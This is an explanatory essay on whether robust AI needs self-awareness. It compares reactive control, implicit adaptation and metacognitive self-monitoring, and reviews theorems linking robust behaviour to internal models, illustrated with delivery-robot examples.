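# Is self-awareness needed for robust AI? Reflection and reactive robustness compared

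## What do self-awareness, reflection and reactive robustness mean in a machine?

A robust AI system keeps working acceptably when conditions differ from those of its training. Self-awareness, in the functional sense, is information a system has about its own state, abilities or situation and can act on. It does not imply conscious experience. Some researchers think a machine cannot be very robust without self-awareness, because a system with no information about its own failures can do little to stop them from accumulating. Others think broad training, fast feedback, redundant parts and separate alarms make a machine just as robust with fewer resources.

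A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement when it reaches a patch of wet leaves. Its left rear wheel begins to slip, so each turn of the wheel pushes the robot forward less than it should. How the robot responds depends on its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

A reactive controller responds directly to its current sensor readings. If a wheel turns faster than the robot is moving, the controller cuts power to that wheel, and if the robot veers left, it steers right. It keeps no estimate of how well it is driving. Reactive robustness means performing well when conditions change by using direct responses like these, without any representation of the system's own competence or reasoning. The robots that Rodney Brooks built from the 1980s onwards are the classic example.

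A second kind of controller has a memory, shaped in training, of its recent commands and their results. After a fraction of a second on the leaves, that memory has changed, and the same camera image now leads to gentler commands. The controller need not contain anything that corresponds to the statement "the wheel is slipping". This is implicit adaptation, which lies between reaction and reflection. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a controller for a four-legged robot. One network compresses the last half second of the robot's states and actions into eight numbers. Another network uses those numbers to set the target positions of the joints a hundred times a second. The eight numbers need not describe the physics correctly, as long as they lead to the right action. In the team's trials, the robot walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, although its simulated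 training had included no sinking ground. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts.

A reflective controller examines its own processing or output and revises what it does. When the robot is on the leaves, the controller detects that its last ten predictions of the robot's movement were all too high and traces the error to the left rear wheel. It then calculates that the robot, with this load, would not get up the ramp at the end of the street, and picks a longer, flat route. This takes time, during which the robot may slide into the kerb. The diagnosis may also be wrong. If the leaves caused the error and the wheel is sound, the detour is unnecessary.

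### Robustness, shift and compounding error

To call the delivery robot "robust" says little until one adds in what respect, and against what. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, build these additions into the definition. They name a target (the thing that should stay stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), a domain (the range of changes that count) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

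d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and "do" means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than merely observing it there. For the robot, T might be the share of parcels that arrive on time, M the grip of the pavement, D everything from dry concrete to wet leaves, and α five percentage points. Ice lies outside that domain, so failure on ice would not count against the claim.

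The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a wider notion. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an international standard that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance across varied circumstances, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should also minimise harm to people. A delivery robot that pulls over and calls its operator has failed on a pure performance measure, but may have done well by NIST's standard. Information about a system's own limits looks most useful for such fallbacks, where a safe action replaces the normal one, so the wider definition favours the case for self-awareness.

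Hornischer (2026) observes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, in practice, most AI researchers use "robustness" to mean some immunity to distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it meets in use. His example is a model that is trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and fly it at night, a case from *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022). Statisticians call this covariate shift. In a concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, though the inputs may look the same as before. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-signal controller that counts the cars in each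 lane. After traffic patterns change, the same count can precede quite different traffic a few minutes later.

For machines that act, the body and the sensors can change too. A scratched lens alters what a robot observes, and a worn tyre alters what its commands accomplish. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five places where a shift can enter: the starting situation, how the machine observes, how it carries out its learned behaviour, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. The shift can happen between training and use, during use, or both. When they ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed. They also mapped a selection of earlier studies and found none that tested a shift in how the machine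 observes or carries out its behaviour. Their selection is limited, but it gives some reason to doubt claims that a method, reflective or reactive, is robust if its supporters don't specify which changes it can handle.

A system can cause some shifts itself. Suppose the delivery robot works out its position by counting wheel turns. The slipping wheel makes it overestimate how far it has travelled, so it turns too early and enters a car park, where its vision system, trained on pavements, makes more mistakes. This is called compounding error, where early mistakes lead to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. The same survey of robotics describes a drone whose aggressive flying takes it outside the conditions in which its learned models are accurate.

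Kumar and colleagues faced this problem when training their adaptation network. If they had shown it only examples of smooth walking, it would have been unprepared for its own stumbles. So they let the untrained network influence the simulated robot, recorded the resulting bad walks together with the correct answers, trained the network on them, and repeated this until it stopped improving. This method puts the system's own errors into its training data without using a self-model, and it is a fair example of what sceptics about self-awareness have in mind.

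### Monitoring and control

The usual account of reflection comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided a cognitive system into two levels. The object-level carries out the task, such as memorising a word or, in the robot's case, driving. The meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object-level, something like a running simulation. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object-level and updates this model. Through control, it starts an action, lets it continue or stops it. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

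Metacognition means both monitoring one's own processing and using the result to control it. Either can occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An example is a robot that logs every slip for engineers to read the next morning but doesn't change how it drives. A robot that slows down every ten minutes, whether or not anything is wrong, has control without monitoring. A test of monitoring therefore doesn't measure control. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues judge that language models show some capacity for monitoring but often fail to use it to regulate what they do.

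Nelson and Narens insist that monitoring can be useful even when it is inaccurate, because a system can use imperfect introspection to guide what it does. In their experiments, students spent longer studying the items they expected to find hard, which is sensible control. But when told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting everything right on a later test, they recalled only 49%. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes one way such errors arise. An answer that comes easily seems correct, and in hurried reasoning that ease is misleading. Whether a machine's monitor does any better has to be tested case by case.

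Writers on AI use these terms much more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and found no agreed definition of metacognition. The term often means only that a model looks over its output and revises it, but it can also mean a belief about whether one knows something, or a change of strategy when a task changes.

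### From a confidence score to knowledge of one's situation

Self-information comes in degrees. The table orders five kinds, from least to most, with an invented example of each for the delivery robot.

| Kind of self-information | What the robot might hold |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | An 83% probability that the surface ahead is dry |
| Performance monitor | A record of four departures from the planned path in the last minute |
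| Predictive self-model | An estimate that, with this wheel and this load, it will fail on slopes above five degrees |
| Access to internal states | A reading of its own planner, showing that the choice of route ignored the wheel sensors |
| Knowledge of its own situation | The fact that it is on a public street with no engineer nearby, and no longer on the test track |

The order is rough, because a language model can get a full description of its situation from its instructions and still have little usable access to its internal states.

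A confidence score is a borderline case because it can be about the world or about the system. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is reporting a fact about coins. If a classifier gives 50% to a blurred photograph of a common animal, part of that doubt may be epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. That part is information about the classifier, but it can't be identified from the score alone. A score can also be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and still be a poor guide to which particular answers are wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term sensitivity for how well a score picks out the wrong answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark designed around Nelson and Narens's two levels, is based on the related point that producing a correct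 answer and monitoring whether it is correct are different capacities, and that most tests of language models measure only the first.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate without showing how the model arrives at it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the confidence language models put into words bore almost no relation to their accuracy before training, and that further training improved it substantially across ten models and five datasets. A model might achieve this by assessing what it knows, or by learning that questions with certain surface features tend to be hard. Only the first would be self-awareness in any interesting sense. The second relies on a fact about the questions and may fail when their distribution shifts, which is when the difference would show.

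A performance monitor is a clearer case because it tracks the system's own performance. One monitor in the survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) stores how well a robot detected pedestrians at a given place and checks that record when the robot returns. Another method in the survey detects likely failures but needs a human to step in, so the machine itself does only the monitoring. A self-model goes further than a record of the past because it represents the system's body, abilities or processing so that the system can predict its own behaviour or performance, including in new situations.

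All three of these could be located outside the system. An engineer who watched the robot for a month could compile the same record and fit much the same predictive model. A system with access to its internal states might have privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack. If a machine has no privileged access, a separate monitor with equally good data could in principle do everything that its self-monitoring does, and the only reasons to build the monitor in would be convenience and speed.

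Whether a machine has conscious experience is a separate question. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system without experiences could in principle have metacognition, while most animals are poor at metacognition but plausibly do feel things. A robot's estimate of its own wheel can be just as useful on the road whether or not the robot has experiences.

### Three claims in the word "needed"

"Robust AI needs self-awareness" can mean that self-awareness helps make AI robust, that it helps more than anything else that takes the same resources, or that AI can't be robust without it. Writers switch between these meanings, and often use evidence for the weakest claim to support the strongest.

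To show that self-awareness helps, an experimenter needs to compare the same system with and without information about itself, under a stated shift in conditions. But a model that reviews its own answers also gets more computing time, which may explain any improvement. A good control keeps the extra computation and replaces the self-information with something uninformative, such as another system's confidence scores. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompts to reflect improved a language model's reasoning. Without such a control, those results are only partial evidence that self-awareness helps.

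The second claim has to be tested against an alternative with the same budget. That money could go on more varied training data, an extra sensor or an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task whose disagreement signals uncertainty. It could also go on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a separate alarm that flags inputs unlike the training data. The comparison should include delay as well. When Kumar and colleagues fed the robot's whole recent history to a single network, it could run only ten times a second on the robot's small computer, against a hundred for the main network in their final design. Reflection in a walking or driving machine has to work within limits of that order. The comparison also has to cover the shifts that matter to the user, since success under one shift does not establish success under others, as Wibowo and colleagues stress.

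Experiments can't establish the third claim, however many succeed, because a later design might be robust without a self-model. Establishing it requires a proof covering every system in some defined class, and a single robust system in that class without a self-model would refute the claim. Nelson and Narens cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) to argue that the meta-level needs a model. How much any such proof shows depends on how "self-model" is defined. The eight numbers inside Kumar and colleagues' walking robot reflect, among other things, its payload and the strength of its motors, which are facts about its own body. Under a broad definition, these numbers are a self-model, and the robot is evidence that robustness requires one. But the network was built to produce good movements, and nothing in the robot uses the numbers to predict its own performance. If a self-model has to support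 such predictions, the robot is a counterexample, at least for the terrain it can walk on.

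## Why would a machine need a model of itself, and why might it not?

In the 2000s, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis of the University of Maryland made an unusually explicit case that robust machines should monitor themselves. They started from brittleness, the problem that a system doing its job well can fail completely when conditions move even slightly outside its specification. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) uses "perturbation" for any change, in the world or in the system, that affects performance. A system tolerates perturbations if it quickly returns to its expected performance. This definition allows a large drop in performance if recovery is fast, whereas Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness limits the size of the drop.

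### The argument from unforeseen change

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, spelled out the reasoning a year later. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it looks roughly like this:

1. Designers cannot foresee every change that a machine will meet.
2. A machine that cannot tell it is failing will carry on with whatever is failing.
3. A machine is small compared with the world, and its designers know which measures of its performance matter, so it is easier to model than its surroundings.
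4. Therefore a machine should watch its own performance, and adjust itself when results depart from expectations.

The main alternatives to giving a machine a model of itself are to design in a solution to every problem or to have the machine track a large part of the world. Anderson and colleagues reject tracking the world because nobody can say in advance which parts will matter. They argue that a machine that monitors its own performance will detect any change that affects that performance, and that other changes aren't worth spending resources on.

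Anderson and colleagues offer two examples against building everything in. In the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, one entrant ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect. Its program registered no obstacle and kept driving forward, and someone eventually had to shut the vehicle down before the motors burned out. In the second example, mission control commanded a satellite to turn away from Earth and observe a distant star, but left out the command to turn back. The satellite's dish then pointed away from Earth, so no new command could reach it. A simple expectation might have exposed either problem: a vehicle with its motors on should be moving forward, and a satellite should receive signals from Earth often. Anderson and colleagues don't name the satellite or cite a report of its loss, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

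Anderson and Perlis's remedy is the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes a departure from its expectations, assesses what might be wrong and what it could do, and puts a response in place. The response can range from recalibrating a sensor to retraining a behaviour. They stress that the loop can help even when the assessment fails, because a system that has noticed trouble can still ask for help, use trial and error, or give up and work on something else.

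The loop can also monitor a system's reasoning. Anderson and Perlis built it on a logic in which each inference takes one clock tick and the system can refer back to its own earlier steps. If its store of beliefs contains both a statement and its negation at step *i*, the system records the conflict at step *i* + 1. It can then stop using both until it has resolved the conflict. It does not search for every hidden inconsistency, since no general procedure could find them all. This is self-monitoring in a fuller sense than checking whether a vehicle has moved, because the anomaly is in the system's own record of its conclusions.

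By 2008 the group was making a stronger claim, that coping with perturbations always involves reasoning about oneself. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues point out that all fifteen vehicles in the 2004 Grand Challenge met a situation they were unprepared for, and that several got stuck on embankments. They suggest that a vehicle with a self-model of its control and sensing might have diagnosed its own failure. They compare it to someone from the desert who is suddenly put down on a skating rink, notices that their usual gait feels strange, pays attention to how they are walking, works out what has changed and becomes more careful. The fence and the satellite don't support the group's claim, since in both cases a single expectation would have been enough to raise the alarm.

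### Wise machines and self-improving agents

More recent versions of the argument are about learned systems, whose designers know much less about how they work. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), a preprint by psychologists and computer scientists, argues that human wisdom relies on two sorts of strategy for handling problems that can't be solved by calculation. People use object-level strategies, often rules of thumb, to deal with the problem itself. They use metacognitive strategies to manage those rules, by seeking missing information, deciding between rules that conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense. For example, a leading cardiologist might consult a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. A metacognitive AI, as the preprint defines it, would model its own computations and use that model to improve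 later ones.

They apply this to three ways AI systems fail to be robust. A system may be unreliable, giving very different outputs for similar inputs. Monitoring would let it reject strategies that are too inconsistent. It may be biased, meaning wrong in a predictable direction. It could then look for gaps in its training data and request more data. Or it may be inflexible and do worse on new inputs, in which case it should at least lower its confidence.

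All of this is argued by analogy with people, without an experiment on a machine. Each remedy also assumes that the monitor can detect what the rest of the system missed. A system with a biased sample of the world has to discover the bias from that sample, or from knowledge of how people collected it. Johnson and colleagues also attribute much of human robustness to rules of thumb. Simple rules use few inputs, so they are less likely to overfit, or fit accidental features of past data. This suggests that some robustness comes from the object level, without monitoring. Johnson and colleagues leave open where metacognition would not be worthwhile.

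Language models may need a habit of checking their own work more than they need a model of themselves. Suppose a chatbot can find the mistake in its own proof when a user asks it to look, but never looks unprompted. Training might teach it to check at the right time without giving it any detailed representation of its own processing.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, apply the argument to learning a task rather than doing one. They discuss self-improving agents, which gather experience and train on it with little human help. People fix the learning procedure of most such agents in advance. STaR, for example, attempts problems and trains on the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Liu and van der Schaar predict that fixed procedures will fail when the tasks change or the agent itself improves. Checking final answers works for arithmetic but is little help to an agent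 that must learn fine motor skills. A procedure may also stop working if the agent's ability to produce solutions improves faster than its ability to judge them. So they want the agent to assess its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and revise the plan.

Liu and van der Schaar support this hypothesis with three case studies. The most relevant is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task accordingly, and it outperformed a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. This is some evidence that choosing tasks based on current skills helps. But Voyager's method of learning a skill was fixed, so the result doesn't show that an agent needs to revise how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and say the hypothesis needs systematic study. They also reject full autonomy,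 because an agent in sole charge of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks argued against the idea that machines need models. Many robots of the 1970s and 1980s used their sensors to build an internal description of the room, planned from that description, and then acted. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks proposed doing without the central description. A robot that senses often and connects its sensors to its motors by short paths can use the world itself as its model, so it has no internal copy to keep up to date.

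His robots were built in layers, each connecting sensing to action on its own. In an early one called Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby objects. The second made it wander by picking a new random heading about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant places and steered towards them. The higher layers influenced the lower ones without replacing them, so the robot still avoided people and furniture if the third layer failed or was slow. That robustness came from redundancy, as the bottom layer carried on without any part of Allen having to detect the failure.

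Brooks was mainly objecting to models of the world, but much of his argument also applies to a machine's model of itself. Like a world model, a self-model is a stored description that can be wrong or out of date, and consulting it takes time. A robot that can measure its own speed at every moment may have little use for a model of how fast it should be going.

The fence shows the limit of using the world as a model. A robot has access to the world only through its sensors, and the vehicle's sensors did not register the fence. Brooks could answer that the vehicle should have had another sensor, perhaps a bumper or a measure of the current in its motors, wired to a layer that backs away. That would have worked, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem. Reactive control is also weak when the relevant facts are beyond the sensors' range or in the future. For example, a delivery robot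 at the bottom of a ramp can't sense that it will get stuck halfway up.

### Robustness without foresight

Brooks often appealed to evolution, which took far longer to produce creatures that move and react well than to get from there to human reasoning. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument from evolution, about unknown unknowns, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. These are possibilities that nobody has thought of or can assign a probability to. A system is robust to them if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

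Their leading example is the zebra mussel. In the late 1980s it travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships, spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Nothing in the mussel's past had prepared it for the Great Lakes in particular, evolution has no foresight, and a mussel presumably has nothing like metacognition.

Lehman and colleagues explain such cases with what they call diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. Other organisms also keep changing, which creates new situations that no one planned. Lineages that can't cope die out, and this test has no time limit. Most machine learning instead uses what they call anticipate-and-train, in which people collect problems, add others they think might arise, train one system on all of them and release it into a world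 that keeps changing.

Some of the strategies that survive this filter are very simple. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. Mice are afraid of open spaces. Spare capacity is the engineering equivalent. Extra fuel in an aeroplane, for example, helps in many emergencies that nobody foresaw. None of these strategies requires the animal or the aircraft to represent its own competence.

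Lehman and colleagues criticize the assumptions of machine learning and do not argue against self-models. How far their examples count against self-models depends on whether one looks at evolution or at its products. Evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce robust things, but not that those things can do without self-monitoring. Lehman and colleagues mention fear and surprise as signals that an animal is in a new situation and should be cautious, and these signals are at least similar to the alarm in the metacognitive loop. Their other standard example of robustness is a person who learned to drive in the United States and then drives in Britain with some discomfort, which is a case where the driver has plenty of metacognition.

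There is also a selection effect, because people notice the mussels that took over a lake and not the species that died in the ballast tank. Even successful designs eventually fail. Trilobites lasted over 200 million years before they went extinct. Evolution continues after such losses because other lineages remain, but the owner of a single satellite has no spare. The method suits fleets better, but Lehman and colleagues warn that if hundreds of cars run the same driving program, the same rare weather could make all of them fail on the same day. Self-monitoring would not obviously fix this, because identical cars would have monitors with the same blind spots. A fleet that runs several different programs would be less likely to stop all at once.

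### What designers still have to foresee

The claim that designers can't foresee everything is hard to dispute, but it also applies to the monitor. A monitor needs expectations to check and responses to try. In Schmill and colleagues' system, expectations are either specified by the designer or learned by the monitor, but the designer has to declare the available responses. If nobody expected the delivery robot to damage flower beds, and its monitor checks only arrival times, the robot can keep damaging them without raising an alarm.

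The Maryland group answers that failures have many possible causes but fall into far fewer kinds, and that there are even fewer ways of coping with them. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, contends that an intelligent system needs only a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies. This is plausible for the satellite. A timer could turn the dish back to Earth if too many hours passed without a command. Its designer wouldn't need to know why contact might stop, because the timer would cover forgotten commands and many faults nobody has imagined. But Schmill and colleagues presented the general claim as a hypothesis they were still testing, and one well-chosen example isn't enough to confirm it.

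Broad training also reduces how much designers have to foresee. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, for instance, coped with kinds of ground missing from its training. Lehman and colleagues accept that very large and varied training data, together with neural networks' ability to generalise, handle many ordinary situations well. They doubt that this extends to new kinds of situations, and give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom. A network that has learned to sort mushrooms by cap size and thickness may classify the new one as edible because it resembles edible ones, even though it would be wiser not to eat it.

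The mushroom is also a problem for the metacognitive loop. If the loop only compares results with expectations, it can't detect anything wrong until the agent has eaten the mushroom. This kind of monitoring helps with mistakes the agent can survive and correct, such as pushing at a fence. To avoid a mistake that is fatal the first time, the system needs caution beforehand, which could come from a self-model, a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, or a simple aversion to new food. Detecting novelty isn't enough, though, because the right response to a novel situation depends heavily on the context, as Lehman and colleagues note.

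### Does noticing failure take a self-model?

A machine that can't tell it is failing may still change course, so the premise that it will persist is false as stated. With only its two lower layers running, Allen would not have stayed at an invisible fence for long. It kept no record of success or failure, but one of its random headings would eventually have led it away. Random movement is a crude safeguard, though, and it wastes effort when nothing is wrong.

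A machine can do better by comparing what happened with what should have happened, and for this it needs only an expected outcome. Even Brooks's robot Allen did this. Its third layer chose a heading, but the lowest layer often pushed the robot off course to avoid obstacles. The third layer had no model of how the lowest layer worked. It used the turning of the wheels to measure where the robot had actually gone, then corrected the heading.

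The rule "motors on, so the position should change" predicts an effect of the machine's own action, so it could be called a tiny self-model. But if it counts as one, the claim that robust machines need a self-model is close to trivial, because an engineer can implement the rule as a threshold on two sensor readings, and a separate alarm bolted to the chassis could apply it equally well. It takes a mathematical proof to settle whether a robust machine must contain a richer model, even one its designers never intended.

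Diagnosis is where a self-model has more to offer. Early versions of the metacognitive loop went straight from a violated expectation to a response. Schmill and colleagues added a separate stage in between because the same symptom can have several causes. Suppose a learning agent moves to a square where it has always found a reward, and this time no reward registers. The reward may have moved, in which case the agent should relearn where to go. Or the sensor that detects the reward may have broken, in which case relearning would make things worse. The system assigns probabilities to the possible failures and ranks the possible repairs by expected cost:

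expected cost = cost of the repair × (1 − probability that it will work).

A cheap repair with a fair chance of success can therefore come before an expensive one that is almost certain to work.

Even here, the system could instead try repairs one after another. Anderson and Perlis count trial and error among the useful responses to an anomaly that the system can't explain. A diagnosis saves some failed attempts, so it is most useful when attempts are slow, use a lot of resources or can't be undone. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa can simply try different movements, while the satellite has less room to experiment.

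Monitoring also has costs of its own, because a monitor can miss real problems and report false ones. Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when it improves performance:

*D* × *V* > *F* × *I*,

where *D* is the number of real problems it detects over some period, *V* the average benefit of responding to one, *F* the number of false alarms and *I* the average cost of responding to a false alarm. Imagine that over a month the delivery robot's monitor catches 4 real faults and saves 10 minutes each time, but also raises 30 false alarms that cost 2 minutes each. It gains 40 minutes and loses 60, so the robot would do better without it. In a wet autumn with 12 real faults, the same monitor gains 120 minutes and is well worth having, provided the computing it needs doesn't cost more than the hour it saves. The group's experiments with learning agents in grid worlds also suggested that drastic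 responses to very small changes do harm. How much a monitor helps thus depends on how often conditions change and by how much, as well as on how good the monitor is.

A monitor of this kind will also miss changes that could help the robot. If a shortcut opens on a street that the robot always avoids, its deliveries still go as expected and the monitor detects nothing. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this case, which qualifies their claim that monitoring performance reveals every change worth knowing about.

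### Is a machine easier to model than its surroundings?

A machine's parts are often easier to model than its surroundings. An engineer can list a delivery robot's wheels, motors and sensors, but no one could list everything on a city street. The robot's abilities, however, depend on its surroundings, so a self-model that describes them is subject to distribution shift. Suppose the self-model predicts that the robot will fail on slopes above five degrees, which was true on dry concrete. On wet leaves, it may fail at two degrees. To keep the estimate accurate, the robot has to take account of the leaves, which means modeling some of the world as well as itself.

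The machine changes as well. Anderson and colleagues note in their introduction that sensors drift out of calibration, parts wear or break, and stored knowledge can become corrupted. A self-model made before such a change no longer describes the machine accurately. Schmill and colleagues allow for this by including an outdated predictive model among the faults their system can diagnose. But the system can detect an outdated self-model only by comparing predictions with results, so the comparison has to keep working even when the self-model is wrong.

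Agents that improve themselves change quickly, and Liu and van der Schaar concede that an agent's initial ability to assess itself may not remain adequate as it develops. Anderson and colleagues had in mind small learning programs whose designers knew what good performance meant. A large language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters, and nobody can list everything its users will ask of it, so it is far from obvious that the model is easier to model than the tasks it faces.

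Expectations based on a machine's purpose stay correct under more conditions than predictions of its abilities. A satellite should receive signals from Earth even if one of its gyroscopes has failed, and a delivery van should get closer to its destination on any road surface. These expectations become wrong only when the job changes, but the machine can check them only once it has begun to act. A robot that correctly predicts it can't climb a ramp will avoid getting stuck halfway, while one that only checks its progress will discover the problem on the slope. To be correct, the prediction must account for the current condition of the robot's wheel and the leaves on the ramp.

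## Can it be proved that a robust agent must model itself?

According to several theorems, an agent that performs well enough must contain some kind of model. Writers on AI often cite these theorems as proof that capable machines need models. Most of the theorems concern models of the world, and whether they also require a model of the agent itself depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in a summary.

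### The good regulator theorem

The oldest is the theorem that Nelson and Narens cited to argue that the meta-level needs a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as a thermostat, that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together produce an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful if the outcome had the lowest possible entropy, meaning it was as predictable as possible. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, which roughly means that their structures must match.

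The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. Always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome would make outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and the simplest optimal regulator also gives only one response in each state.

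Conant and Ashby's proof establishes only a mapping from states to responses, which they call a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that this mapping could be trivial. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its garage delivers no parcels, whatever the weather. It counts as an excellent regulator because its outcome is perfectly predictable, yet its "model" of the street contains only the instruction to stay put.

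A later theorem defines "model" more carefully. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change with new evidence much as a statistician's would. They add that this interpretation is optional and that one with a simpler model may be more useful. Even one of Brooks's reactive robots has a model in this sense if it does its job, so the theorem is not an argument against Brooks.

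In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) looks for conditions that would force a regulator to build an internal model. In his setup, the regulator first receives data about the system and can keep only a summary of them. Later it receives a second input that determines its task, and it must respond using only the summary and this input. A delivery robot would be in this position if it inspected a street in the morning, stored a few numbers, and learned only at noon where to take its parcels.

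Suppose the robot performs as well as its data allow, and its summary contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose also that the noon tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the street would require different actions in at least one task. Then the summary must contain exactly the probabilities that the morning's data support. If two mornings supported different beliefs but produced the same summary, the robot would act identically on both days in every task, which would be a mistake in at least one of them. In Wentworth's terms, an information bottleneck forces the use of a model.

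This is a real model, but what it models depends on the tasks. If some deliveries depend on the grip of the robot's left rear wheel, the summary has to include information about that wheel. If none do, the summary can leave the robot out altogether.

### Causal models from robust behaviour

Wentworth's regulator faces many tasks, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent faces many distribution shifts. Their agent makes one decision after observing part of its environment. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible. An experimenter can change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value or adding noise, and can choose at random between such changes. The agent learns which change the experimenter has made but cannot retrain.

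Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision under all these changes, its decisions are enough to work out the full causal structure behind its results. This structure includes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. The theorem holds for all tasks of this kind except the rare ones where the numbers happen to cancel out. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing.

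The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a fast and a slow mode before it can see the pavement. Compared with slow mode, fast mode saves 10 minutes on dry ground and loses 30 on wet leaves, so it is the better choice while the chance of leaves is below 25%. An experimenter announces that she will scatter wet leaves with probability *p* and otherwise leave the pavement alone. If *q* is the chance of leaves on an ordinary day, the total chance is now

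*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If the robot switches to slow mode when *p* reaches 1/6, the total must be 25% at that point, which gives *q* = 10%. The experimenter has found *q* without opening the robot or looking at the street. Richens and Everitt's procedure repeats this with many mixtures of changes to recover the whole causal model.

They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret decisions under such changes. Together the two results show that robustness in their sense is equivalent, in terms of information, to having a causal model of the environment.

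This strong result gives limited support to the case for self-awareness, because the agent is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt correctly point out that an agent that isn't told still needs all the knowledge it would need in this easier situation. But the Maryland group argued for self-monitoring largely on the grounds that a machine has to notice unannounced trouble, and the theorem doesn't cover noticing.

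The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its result. This fits a program that classifies X-rays but not a robot that drives. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expect that they could remove it. The theorem covers the loss of some of the agent's inputs, as when a camera fails, but not changes to its decision, such as a fault that turns "left" into "right".

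A variable in the environment can describe the agent's own body. If the condition of a delivery robot's wheel affects which route is best, and the robot chooses well however an experimenter changes the wheel, then its decisions contain a model of how the wheel affects its deliveries. One could use that model to predict the robot's performance, so it would meet even a fairly demanding definition of a self-model. But the robot would need no privileged access to itself. The proof shows how an outsider can extract the model from behaviour alone.

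### Many goals in an unchanging world

A year later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a companion result about agents that can pursue many goals. Here the agent's actions do change the world. The agent can see the full state of its environment, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

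From the agent's choices one can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a robot gets over a certain kerb half the time and has a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it can manage long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, since a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

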